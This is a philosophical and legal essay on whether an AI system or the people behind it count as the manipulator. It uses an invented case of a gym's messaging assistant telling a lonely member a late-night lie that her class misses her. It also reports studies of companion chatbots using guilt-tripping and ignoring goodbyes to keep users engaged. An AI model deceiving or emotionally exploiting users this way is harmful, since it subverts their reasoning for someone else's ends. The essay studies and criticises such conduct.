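# When an AI system is the manipulator and not just someone's tool

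## What manipulation is, and what it means to call someone the manipulator

Manipulation is influence on what a person believes, feels or chooses by means other than reasons or force, though philosophers still disagree about its exact definition. Salespeople, advertisers, politicians and relatives all practise it. When a conversational AI system is involved, it can also be hard to say who the manipulator is. If a chatbot plays on someone's loneliness to keep them paying for a subscription, the manipulator might be the person who instructed it, the company that offers it to the public, the company that trained it, the chatbot itself, or several of these together. Calling the chatbot the manipulator leaves open whether it is conscious, blameworthy or a legal person.

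An invented example helps distinguish the possible manipulators. Dana wants to cancel her gym membership. The gym answers its members through an AI messaging assistant. A software company trained the assistant, and the gym's manager gives it instructions.

In version A the manager writes the message himself. He tells Dana how much work the trainers put into her and how let down they will feel. The assistant fixes the spelling, smooths the tone and sends it.

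In version B, the manager types "keep her, whatever works" and goes home. The assistant infers from Dana's past chats that she is lonely. It waits until late evening, then tells her that her class keeps asking after her, although nobody in the class has asked.

In version C, the manager wants polite, truthful reminders and says so. But the software company trained the assistant by rewarding it whenever a member stayed, and the assistant acts just as it did in version B, with the same late hour and the same lie about the class.

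The manager is the *user*, the person who gives the instructions. The gym is the *deployer*, the organisation that offers the system to the public, and the software company is the *developer*. Dana is the *target*.

### Between reasons and force

Rational persuasion and coercion, the two neighbours of manipulation, are easier to describe than manipulation itself. If Dana would lose a discount by leaving her gym, telling her so gives her a reason to stay that she can weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny. Coercion works through threats or force. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Manipulation* that it is usually "transparent and blunt", since a threat has no effect unless the victim knows about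 it. If the gym threatened to get Dana sacked for cancelling, she would know exactly what it was doing.

Manipulation interferes with how a person chooses among her options but, unlike coercion, doesn't change the options themselves. The philosopher Joseph Raz drew roughly this contrast, and it explains why a manipulated person still acts voluntarily.

Defining manipulation as any influence that lies between reasons and force would include too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence about what they are like on an ordinary day, yet hardly anyone would call that manipulative. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets may tell smokers nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulation either. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of distinguishing manipulation from similar kinds of influence the demarcation problem.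 They also note that defining manipulation only by what it is not relies on notions of coercion and persuasion that are not very clear themselves.

### Three accounts of how manipulation works

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most positive definitions into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

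One account says that manipulation bypasses reason. Suppose a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation says that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that "10% die" would be less persuasive. The two statements carry the same information, so if the wording tips the patient's decision, something other than the patient's reasoning has made the difference. But it is unclear what counts as bypassing reason. A strict reading covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but misses guilt trips, flattery and nearly everything else that people actually complain of. If any influence that is not rational counts, the account also covers wearing a suit to a job interview. One could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then one would have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Newer versions therefore drop the idea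 that manipulation bypasses reason. For Massimo Renzo, the manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. This fits Dana's case rather well, since she does deliberate about the classmates she thinks miss her, but those classmates don't exist.

A beach hotel practises trickery when it advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees, to use one of Sunstein's examples. Trickery can also target desires and emotions. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, so inducing guilt far out of proportion to an offence counts as well as inducing a false belief. Philosophers who hold this kind of view disagree about whose standards matter. Some require the manipulator to think the belief or emotion faulty, while others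 require only that it be faulty. The two conditions usually coincide in human manipulators, but the choice between them matters a great deal for AI systems, because the first requires the system to have an opinion about whether the guilt it induces is warranted.

The trickery account does not easily cover a teenager who asks for a new phone every evening until a parent gives in. The teenager tells no lies, and everyone involved knows what is happening. The pressure account fits this case better. It places manipulation on a scale between persuasion, which uses no pressure, and coercion, which uses so much that no reasonable person would resist. In an early version, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the peace. Most writers who defend this kind of account hold that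 pressure is enough for manipulation, but few think that all manipulation is pressure.

Each account misses cases that another covers, so some philosophers join them with an "or". In 1978, for example, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. But this doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle has more recently argued that both work by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or feeling, or a choice against one's own better judgement, which is what he thinks happens when people give in to pressure. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any list of conditions can define manipulation. He thinks influence counts as manipulation when it resembles clear cases, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites these cases.

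Only some of this has to be settled before anyone can say who manipulated Dana. The message in versions B and C contains a lie, plays on a weakness, arrives at an hour when she is likely to feel it most, and makes leaving seem like letting people down. As a type of influence, it counts as manipulation on all three accounts. Version A is harder. If the trainers really did work hard and really will be disappointed, the message contains nothing false, so on the trickery account the answer depends on whether the guilt is excessive for someone who merely wants to stop paying for a gym. On the pressure account, it hardly matters whether the guilt is excessive. Classifying the type of influence doesn't settle whether manipulation also requires something of the manipulator, such as an intention, and that question makes versions B and C difficult.

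### Must it be hidden, and must it do harm?

Many definitions require manipulation to be covert. In influential work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes covertness in its working definition, which is influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". The standard counterexample is the open guilt trip. In another of Sunstein's examples, a father urges his grown child to visit, adding that he raised the child and may not live much longer. The child can see exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to book a flight.

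Defenders of covertness can reply that only the intention has to be hidden, although the teenager who wants a phone hides nothing. They might also say that open pressure is really mild coercion, or that the manipulator only has to try to stay hidden, even if the attempt fails. The coercion reply seems weakest to me, since the father threatens nothing and removes no option, and the other two save the definition by loosening it. It seems safer to say, as Jongepier and Klenk suggest, that people are easier to manipulate when they don't notice the influence, whether or not covertness is part of the definition. Dana might well guess that a machine wrote the late-night message to keep her fee coming in, and she might stay anyway.

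Whether manipulation must harm its target is also disputed. Most familiar examples leave the victim worse off, as when Iago destroys Othello, but a friend might use a guilt trip to stop someone from going back to an abusive partner, and that still looks like manipulation, possibly justified. Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. On their definition, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it subverts the target's ability to think the matter through. It does *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the changed belief or behaviour is bad for the target. They measured the two separately in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, counting how often a model used manipulative cues and, as a proxy for outcome harm, measuring how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change.

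So the message may have manipulated Dana even if keeping her membership made her healthier. Legislators can reasonably require more than manipulation before they prohibit something. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That limit on the ban need not change what the word "manipulation" means.

### Cause, authorship, blame and liability

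"Who manipulated Dana?" can have at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

One question is what caused the influence. Their test counts anything as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. In version C, the training on retention rates, the manager's decision to use the assistant, the records of Dana's chats and the assistant's own output all count as causes, so causation alone cannot identify a manipulator.

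Another question is whose act the manipulation was. This is the question of *attribution*, and it is what people disagree about when they argue over whether an AI system can be a manipulator. It is separate from the question of who is to blame, a distinction that owes much to the philosopher Gary Watson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry illustrates the idea behind it with Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, whom a sadistic dictator brings up in his own image. JoJo tortures people and is glad to be the sort of man who does. His cruelty is his own in an obvious sense, but Wolf argues that blaming him may be unfair, since his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with it. Children are a more everyday example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory on which small children cannot manipulate anyone would be hard to believe, even though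 we blame them less for manipulating people.

Attributionists reject the gap. They hold that once an act is attributable to someone in the right way, blame requires nothing more. But by "the right way" they mean roughly that the act reflects the agent's own evaluative judgements, and we require much less than that to say that the four-year-old manipulated her grandmother.

Legal liability is different again. A crime normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mental element, *mens rea*, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, the most widely used claim in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. The law can also hold one party liable for what another did, as when an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs. If an employee at the front desk had told Dana the lie about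 her class, a court might hold the gym liable even though nobody would think the gym itself had told the lie.

According to Porter and colleagues, causing something is necessary for being its author and for being liable for it, and being its author is necessary for deserving blame. None of these conditions is sufficient, so someone can cause something without being its author or being liable for it, and can be its author without deserving blame.

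Their framework assumes from the start that AI systems cannot be morally or legally responsible, though it allows that they can cause things and have tasks. No legal system counts them as persons, and on this view they are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The framework even marks the "decisions" and "actions" of machines with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones. The assumption is reasonable given its notion of authorship, which requires voluntary control and knowledge. But someone who says that the assistant manipulated Dana may mean something weaker, closer to what we mean about the four-year-old, and an assumption about moral responsibility cannot refute that.

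Their caution has a practical basis. Companies may use the apparent independence of their systems to avoid blame, and talk of what "the AI" did makes this easier. People can also wrongly blame the nearest human. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. In version C the nearest human is a manager who asked for the truth. Both dangers come from confusing the four questions. Even if the assistant was the manipulator in version C, the developer that rewarded it for retention may be no less blameworthy or liable.

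### When the target is the user

In Dana's case, a manager wants something from her. With companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or romance, there is often no such person. Any instructions come from the user, who is also the target. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how these chatbots respond when users try to end a conversation. The researchers had a language model play the user for a few exchanges and then say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each of six apps. They found six manipulative tactics, including hinting at a benefit for staying, implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, and ignoring the goodbye.

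A lonely user did not ask for any of that, so the only human or corporate candidates for the manipulator are the deployer and the developer, which may be the same company. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* now places a duty on one of them. The operator of a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one. The act also gives individuals a right to sue, according to *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The law specifies what operators must prevent but leaves open who the manipulator is, which a legislature does not need to decide.

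Philosophers do try to decide it. With human manipulation we typically know who did it, Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, remark, whereas online the question of who is harder to answer, "if that question makes sense at all". Four positions compete:

- The AI is always someone's instrument: manipulation takes a mind that intends the influence or is reckless about it, an AI system has no such mind, and so the manipulator in all three versions is the manager, the gym or the developer, if it is anyone.
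- A system can manipulate without intending anything, because what makes influence manipulative is how it works on the target, and the lie about the class works on Dana in the same way whatever produced it.
- A system manipulates only if it aims at the influence, which in Dana's case means that it chose the lie and the late hour because of the effect it predicted they would have on her.
- User, company and system can share the manipulation, each supplying part of what makes it manipulative, so that the search for a single manipulator may be a mistake.

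## The view that the AI is always someone's instrument

On the instrument view, an AI system can carry manipulation from one person to another, as a letter can, but it can never be the manipulator. Defenders of this view can draw on the philosophical argument about states of mind and on innocent agency, an old criminal law doctrine about people who commit crimes through others who don't know or understand what they are doing.

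### The state of mind a manipulator needs

If a shopkeeper hangs up last month's "final day of sale" sign by mistake, some customers may hurry to buy things they would otherwise have left on the shelf. The sign affects them much as a trick would, but few people would say that the shopkeeper manipulated them. Manipulation seems to require something in the manipulator's mind that the shopkeeper lacks.

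An intention to lead the customers astray would be enough, but the philosophers Marcia Baron and Kate Manne think that manipulation requires less than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their accounts. Baron thinks that manipulation, like a crime, has a mens rea, which is "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get another person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. She need not want to deceive anybody. A car salesman fits this description if he would happily sell by telling the truth but uses fear when the truth doesn't work. Baron adds that the manipulator need not be aware of her own intention.

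Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives when she thinks they pay her too little attention. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne thinks Joan is still manipulating them, and suggests that "people can even behave manipulatively despite consciously intending not to". Someone who believes that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but the denial sounds strained because people like Joan are familiar.

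The philosophical argument for the instrument view is that machines fail to meet even these modest requirements. To manipulate Dana, a thing must have an aim concerning her and a reckless attitude to how it achieves that aim, whether or not it is aware of either. On this view, the messaging assistant has no aims or attitudes, so it did not manipulate her, even though its message looked like manipulation. The message may still reflect a person's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some technologies as "extensions or embodiments of their designer's manipulative intentions".

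Baron and Manne have made one half of this argument harder to defend. If people can manipulate without realizing what they are doing, a machine's lack of self-awareness doesn't rule it out as a manipulator. A defender can answer that an unconscious motive is still a motive. We attribute one to Joan because it fits the rest of her life, such as her mood when a present goes unnoticed, and the assistant has no such life. Whether an aim needs that kind of background is disputed, so defenders of the instrument view cannot just assume that it does.

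The case for this view is stronger when it relies on recklessness. In criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. If Baron means roughly what lawyers mean by the word, it seems that only something capable of caring can be reckless. The assistant's lack of care for Dana isn't enough to make it reckless, since a falling roof tile doesn't care about her either and nobody would call it reckless.

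### Acting through someone else

If this argument works, it clears the assistant, but it doesn't show that the manager told Dana the lie about her class in version B, since he neither wrote nor read it. Criminal lawyers deal with similar problems through the doctrine of innocent agency, which attributes an innocent agent's act to the person who used that agent to commit it.

The leading case is *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840. A mother had boarded her baby with a nurse and wanted it dead. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse thought the baby didn't need medicine and put the bottle away, but her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for legal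 practitioners, explains that the law imputes the innocent child's act to the mother, which makes her a murderer because she intended the death.

*The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) describes two cases. In 1575 a man named Saunders handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court found Saunders guilty of murder. In 1884 an employee gave a bookkeeper false information, which the bookkeeper entered in the firm's books in good faith. The court convicted the employee of falsifying the accounts as a principal, as if he had made the entries himself. That case is the closest of the three to Dana's, because the bookkeeper only passed on words.

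Modern codes state the doctrine as two conditions. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US criminal legislation, the defendant must have the kind of culpability that the offence requires and must cause an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in the prohibited conduct. Section 11.3 of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code has much the same structure. The defendant must have a fault element, such as intention, for each physical element of the offence, and must procure conduct by another person that would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it himself. Both codes combine the defendant's mental state with another person's conduct to make the defendant liable.

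Procuring an offence means intentionally causing it. The Attorney-General's Department illustrates this with a car passenger who gets the driver drunk. If the driver knows what he is drinking, the passenger aids and abets the offence of drunk driving. If the passenger spikes the driver's drinks and the driver doesn't know he is over the limit, the passenger has caused the offence and so procures it.

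An Australian prosecutor must prove that the defendant procured the agent's conduct, but doesn't have to prove that the agent was innocent. The guide calls the doctrine's name misleading, and treats section 11.3 as an extension of the ordinary law of complicity.

*Cogan and Leak*, an English case from 1976, shows where the doctrine becomes contentious. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Leak had led Cogan to believe that she did. English law then gave husbands immunity from conviction for raping their wives. The court nevertheless held Leak guilty of aiding and abetting rape and added that he could have been tried as the principal offender, acting through Cogan.

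Hardly anyone wanted Leak to go free, but many lawyers disliked the second part of the court's reasoning. To charge Leak as the principal, a prosecutor would have had to allege that he had intercourse with his wife without her consent. Alldridge points out that this did not happen and, under the law at the time, would not have been a crime if it had. Section 11.3 rules out the court's approach because it applies only if the conduct would have been an offence had the procurer engaged in it. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, someone who is legally incapable of committing an offence can still be guilty of it through another person, unless that would defeat the purpose of the exemption. The outcome therefore depends largely on how literally one takes the statement that the agent's act is really the principal's.

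### Whether the law needs the doctrine

Glanville Williams, who wrote a standard English textbook on criminal law, took the idea of innocent agency literally. Under a common law rule, nobody could be an accessory unless somebody else was guilty as the principal. Applied strictly, this rule would acquit a person who used a small child to commit a theft, since the child is guilty of nothing and there is no crime to be an accessory to. For Williams, innocent agency solves this because the apparent accessory is really the principal. His example comes from *Oliver Twist*, in which Fagin sends boys out to steal handkerchiefs. If Oliver is under ten, and so too young to commit a crime, Fagin "appropriates" a handkerchief at the moment Oliver takes it, even though Fagin is nowhere near.

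Alldridge thinks the law would be better off without the doctrine, which he calls "a card to be pulled from the sleeve of the prosecutor". In his account, it arose because English courts for a long time could not try an accessory until the principal had been convicted, a rule Parliament did not fully abolish until 1826. So if a poisoner had used a child, the court could either convict the poisoner as the principal or let her go.

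His main argument distinguishes crimes of result from crimes of conduct. Murder is a crime of result because it consists in causing a death. The mother in *Michael* handed over the bottle intending to kill, and her act did kill, so ordinary rules about causation cover her case without any pretence that she fed the baby herself. The same goes for someone who posts a letter bomb or lets a poisonous snake loose near the victim. Theft and burglary are crimes of conduct, which consist in doing a particular thing. For these crimes, the doctrine produces a false indictment, such as one charging Fagin with taking a handkerchief that he got a boy to take.

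The doctrine also creates a puzzle about timing. A crime normally requires the guilty thought and the guilty act to occur together, but Fagin may be asleep when Oliver reaches into the gentleman's pocket. Alldridge would convict Fagin of procuring theft because, in his view, the taking is wrongful whoever does it, and Oliver's age doesn't excuse anyone else.

In 1990, Alldridge doubted that someone who sends a trained monkey or a robot into a house has "entered" the house, as burglary requires. An English court had held in 1911 that a man who sent his dog onto another person's land had not entered the land.

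Williams and Alldridge would punish mostly the same people, but their dispute affects who can be said to have manipulated Dana. If Williams is right, we can say that the manager in version B lied to Dana, just as Fagin took the handkerchief. On Alldridge's view, the manager's own act was to type an instruction and go home, and the lie was a consequence of that act.

The description that the instrument view needs depends on whether manipulation is more like murder, which is defined by its result, or theft, which is defined by conduct. People ordinarily use "manipulate" in both ways. "He manipulated her into staying" describes a result, which someone can bring about through a child, a snake or a chatbot. "He played on her loneliness" describes conduct, and it is much harder to see how a manager could do that through a chatbot if he never knew she was lonely.

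### When the agent is no longer innocent

If the nurse in *Michael* had recognised the laudanum and given it to the baby anyway, because she was tired of looking after it, she would have been the murderer and the mother her accomplice. Lawyers say that the nurse's choice would break the chain of causation between the mother and the death. In the strict version of this rule given by Sanford Kadish, an American theorist of criminal law, any voluntary act breaks the chain if the person performing it knows all the relevant facts and acts autonomously. Without some such rule, many accomplices would count as perpetrators. Alldridge, who reports Kadish's position, suggests limiting the rule to acts for which the person performing them could be convicted.

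An agent can therefore be innocent because they don't know the facts, like the nurse who believed in the medicine, or because they lack capacity, like her son or someone who is insane. Lawyers disagree about whether pressure has the same effect. The Attorney-General's Department applies section 11.3 to a person who collects stolen goods because someone has threatened him. Alldridge reads *Howe*, a 1987 House of Lords decision, as suggesting that in England the doctrine does not cover people who act under duress.

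Agents can also be partly innocent. In *Richards* (1973) a woman hired two men to beat up her husband, and they hurt him less than she had wanted. The trial court convicted her of a more serious wounding offence than theirs because her intention was worse. The appeal court reduced her conviction to match theirs. Williams objected that if a person can act through a completely innocent agent, she should be able to act through a "semi-innocent" one. The House of Lords later reached the result he wanted in *Howe*, holding that a killer's conviction for only manslaughter, for a reason particular to him, does not automatically reduce the guilt of whoever wanted the victim dead.

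Fiction has cases closer to manipulation. Fagin tells Bill Sikes things about Nancy that he knows will enrage him, and Sikes beats her to death. Sikes might plead provocation, which would reduce his crime to manslaughter, but Fagin was calm throughout. Criminal lawyers have discussed Iago and Othello as a similar case. Sikes and Othello plainly have minds and do the killing themselves, yet someone cleverer uses each of them to get what he wants.

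International criminal law goes further. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that this *indirect perpetration* includes acting through innocent agents, fully responsible agents, or a hierarchy that the perpetrator controls. The idea comes from the German doctrine of the *Hintermann*, the man in the background. When a commander's subordinates carry out murders that they fully understand, both the commander and the subordinates can be perpetrators.

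This is a problem for the instrument view, whose defenders tend to speak as if a thing must be either someone's instrument or an author in its own right. The two exclude each other under the strict rule about intervening acts, at least for causation, but not under the Rome Statute. Even full proof that the assistant was the manager's instrument wouldn't settle whether it was also a manipulator.

Being legally innocent also doesn't mean that someone didn't do the act. No court can convict Oliver, but he did take the handkerchief. A father who sends his four-year-old to manipulate her grandmother also acts through an innocent agent, but the child can still be a manipulator. So the doctrine can make the manager the author of what the assistant does, but only the argument about states of mind could show that the assistant is not also an author.

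### The AI system as innocent agent

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied the doctrine to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), giving the instrument view its most precise legal form. One of his three models of liability, *perpetration-via-another*, treats the AI system as an innocent agent, much like a child, and the programmer or user who makes it carry out an offence as the perpetrator. Hallevy does not hold the instrument view himself, since his other models cover people who should have foreseen what their system would do and AI systems that are directly liable. Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* places him among the "expansionists" in this debate.

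In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) compare a person who programs a sophisticated system to break the law with an adult who uses a five-year-old to deliver drugs. They think nearly all crimes involving AI will be *reducible*, meaning that a court can trace the harmful behaviour to a culpable person. In the same way, when someone hits another person with a rock, the law holds the attacker responsible for the battery, not the rock.

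But the innocent-agent model applies only if the person intended the system to cause the prohibited result, or at least knew that it would. Otherwise a prosecutor has to rely on recklessness, or on negligence if the person should have foreseen the risk but didn't, though criminal liability for negligence is more controversial. Abbott and Sarch would extend liability to some harms that nobody could have foreseen, if the person was already committing a crime. If thieves use an AI system to drain a fund and it unexpectedly shuts down the power grid, a new offence could make them liable for the shutdown too.

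Coco objects to calling an AI system an innocent agent, because that doctrine concerns acting through another *person*. He writes of an AI system, "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." In one of his scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. In Coco's view, the specialist commits that crime directly, as if he had pulled a trigger. Coco adds that it matters little whether the system is classed as an innocent agent or an instrument, since the human is a perpetrator either way.

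For criminal liability that is right, but the choice affects how well the instrument view copes with capable systems. A trigger does the same thing whoever pulls it, but a system that infers loneliness from old chats and makes up a story to suit is more like the boy in *Michael*, who did something the mother had not arranged. Abbott and Sarch think that an AI system resembling an autonomous actor that might break the chain of causation is better compared to an innocent agent than to a tool. *Forms of Robot Liability* observes that as robots behave more like people, it becomes more plausible to treat their movements as something like human acts. As that happens, the instrument view has to depend more on the machine's lack of capacity, since it can no longer appeal to the machine's simplicity.

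### Dana and the manager

In version A, the instrument view is correct. The manager chose to make Dana feel guilty and chose the words, while the assistant only corrected his spelling. If the message manipulated her, he was the manipulator. We hardly need the concept of innocent agency to conclude this, just as we hardly need it when a man dictates a letter.

Version B looks easy at first. The manager aimed to get Dana to do what he wanted, and "whatever works" clearly expresses recklessness, so on Baron's account he has a manipulator's mens rea.

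It is hard to connect the manager's state of mind to what happened to Dana. He didn't know that she was lonely, that the assistant would work this out, or that it would invent classmates who missed her. If manipulating a customer were a crime that required intention or knowledge, prosecutors would probably fail to prove either. Fagin's case raises the same question, since he cannot know which pockets his boys will pick. Alldridge notes that people who want to convict Fagin of theft hold him liable only for the thefts he contemplated when he sent the boys out. Fagin at least contemplated thefts of handkerchiefs, whereas the manager contemplated whatever the assistant might do, with no particular act in mind.

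Whether that is enough depends on how much fault we require. Coco imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, so under that standard the general could be guilty as a principal. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge by default, which would be much harder to prove against him. If recklessness is enough for manipulation, as Baron thinks, the manager in version B can be a manipulator even though he never imagined the lie.

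Comparing the AI with a human employee exposes a weakness in this view. Suppose the manager had given the same instruction to a clerk at the front desk. The clerk reads Dana's file, sees that she is lonely, waits until late evening and calls her with the story about the class. The clerk is an adult who knows the facts, and nobody has threatened her. Most people would say that the clerk manipulated Dana and that the manager recklessly led the clerk to do it.

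According to the instrument view, if the assistant takes the clerk's place again, the manager becomes the only manipulator, even though he typed the same words, knew the same facts and went home at the same time.

A defender can reply that innocent agency has always worked this way. The mother in *Michael* is the murderer if the nurse is ignorant, and an accomplice if the nurse knows. That is a fair reply, but the mother wanted the baby dead in both cases, so treating the fatal dose as her act attributes nothing to her that she didn't intend. The manager never had the lie in mind. In version B the assistant chose the weakness, the hour and the story, and under the instrument view these choices are all attributed to the manager because the assistant, the only other candidate, has been ruled out. He deserves plenty of blame for giving that instruction, but it is less obvious that he is the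 one who played on Dana's loneliness.

In version C, the manager lacks even the recklessness that Baron requires. He wanted to keep Dana as a member, but he asked for polite, truthful reminders and, as the example stands, had no reason to think the assistant would use other means. He therefore has no fault for the law to combine with the assistant's conduct. If the mother in *Michael* had honestly believed that the bottle held medicine, the baby's death would have been an accident, and the five-year-old would not have been her innocent agent in a murder.

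Abbott and Sarch imagine a similar case. A shopping program buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects and starts ordering radioactive material on the dark web, and students die as a result. The programmers, the university and the users all had lawful aims and took reasonable care. Innocent agency does not help here, because nobody intended or foresaw anything like this. Abbott and Sarch call this a "Hard AI Crime", a crime that a machine functionally commits even though no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability.

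Version C may not be so hard, because there is another company to consider. First, though, a defender of the instrument view might argue that we should refuse to call the assistant the manipulator, regardless of the philosophical merits.

### The danger of blaming the machine

The practical argument builds on the worry that companies will blame their systems to avoid responsibility. Governments have taken this worry seriously with weapons. Coco cites a UN group of governmental experts, which advised that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapon systems because accountability cannot pass to machines. He also reports that most scholars would hold the "human behind the machine" accountable, whether developer, deployer or operator.

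Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI systems would be theoretically coherent but unwise. A court would have to treat the system as a legal person, which would encourage people to see human qualities in machines and might lead to "rights creep", in which AI systems gradually acquire legal rights, as corporations have done. Abbott and Sarch also warn about businesses that avoid liability by sheltering behind corporations with almost no assets, and about firms that would nominate a junior employee as the "fall guy". An AI system would suit that role even better because it has no career or family to protect.

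These are good reasons to be careful about convicting AI systems, and even about headlines saying that "the AI did it". But they are not evidence about who manipulated Dana, because the claim that the AI did it can be true even if it is convenient for the wrong people.

Legal practice also suggests that the danger is manageable. An Australian court can convict the procurer without first settling whether the agent was innocent. Under the Rome Statute, the soldiers' guilt doesn't release their commander. Similarly, a court would not have to declare the assistant a mere instrument to hold the software company responsible.

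The instrument view also gives companies a reason not to read their systems' transcripts. If there is manipulation only where some person has a guilty mind, a company can avoid the charge by making sure that none of its staff finds out what its system says to people.

### Blaming the developer's carelessness

Someone who holds the instrument view would attribute the manipulation in version C to the software company rather than the manager, because the company rewarded retention and apparently gave too little thought to how the assistant would achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of explanation as one option for technological manipulation. On this proposal, an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing users in manipulative ways. This still traces the manipulation to the designer's mind, but it requires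 only carelessness, not intent.

How well the instrument view handles this case depends on what the company knew. Suppose its engineers had read test conversations full of invented classmates and released the assistant anyway because the retention figures were excellent. Then the company aimed to make people like Dana stay and was reckless about the means, which satisfies Baron's account. The company doesn't need to have heard of Dana, just as a fraudster who sends the same email to a million strangers doesn't need to have heard of his victims. So in this form of version C, a defender of the instrument view can call the company the manipulator without loosening the criteria for manipulation.

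If the engineers never looked, the company was negligent at most. The risk was foreseeable, and after *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a company that trains only for retention can hardly claim otherwise. A court might well hold it liable. But that would not make the manipulation the company's own act, just as holding a gym liable for a front-desk employee's lie would not mean that the gym itself had lied.

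Abbott and Sarch's proposal for hard cases supports this distinction. The law would designate a "Responsible Person" for each AI system, normally the manufacturer or supplier if the system is a commercial product. That person would have a legal duty to supervise the system and could face criminal penalties for negligently failing to do so. Abbott and Sarch say explicitly that the penalty would be for the Responsible Person's own failure, not for the AI system's harmful conduct. The proposal would therefore ensure that someone can always be held accountable without treating that person as the author of what the system did.

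A defender of this view could insist that negligence is enough to make someone the manipulator. But the case against machines began from the claim that manipulation requires an aim and a reckless attitude, and a negligent company need not have been aware of any risk to Dana. If negligence is enough, Baron's mens rea is no longer the reason for excluding the assistant, and the defender needs another one. The most plausible is that negligence is the breach of a duty, and only people and companies have duties. That is consistent, but it replaces the question of what a manipulator's mind must be like with the question of who owes what to whom. A falling roof tile has no duties either, and we didn't need to mention duties to explain why it isn't a manipulator.

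Carelessness can also be divided among so many people that no one person is careless enough to punish. Many people contribute to an AI system, and Coco calls the resulting difficulty of finding one responsible individual the "problem of many hands". Abbott and Sarch describe cases in which several people are each slightly careless, in ways too minor to punish, but together cause serious damage. In the civil law of negligence, the difficulty is foresight. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that because such systems are autonomous, developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate the outcomes, which makes their liability in tort a pressing question.

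In a further variation on version C, the software company does everything a careful developer should. It rewards honesty as well as retention, tests the assistant for months, reads the transcripts and finds nothing wrong. After the release, the assistant still works out that Dana is lonely and sends her the late-night lie about her class. No one intended this, and no one was reckless or negligent. The instrument view implies that nobody manipulated Dana, even though she received the same message as in version B, at the same hour and with the same effect. On this view, she was merely unlucky, like the customers who hurried because of a shopkeeper's old sign.

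A defender can accept that conclusion, and perhaps call what happened "manipulation-like", a term the philosopher Sven Nyholm uses for influence by technologies. But the comparison with the sign is hard to sustain. The sign was up by accident and would have read the same whoever walked past, whereas the assistant's message was about Dana's class and drew on what she had told it about being lonely.

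## The view that a system can manipulate without intending anything

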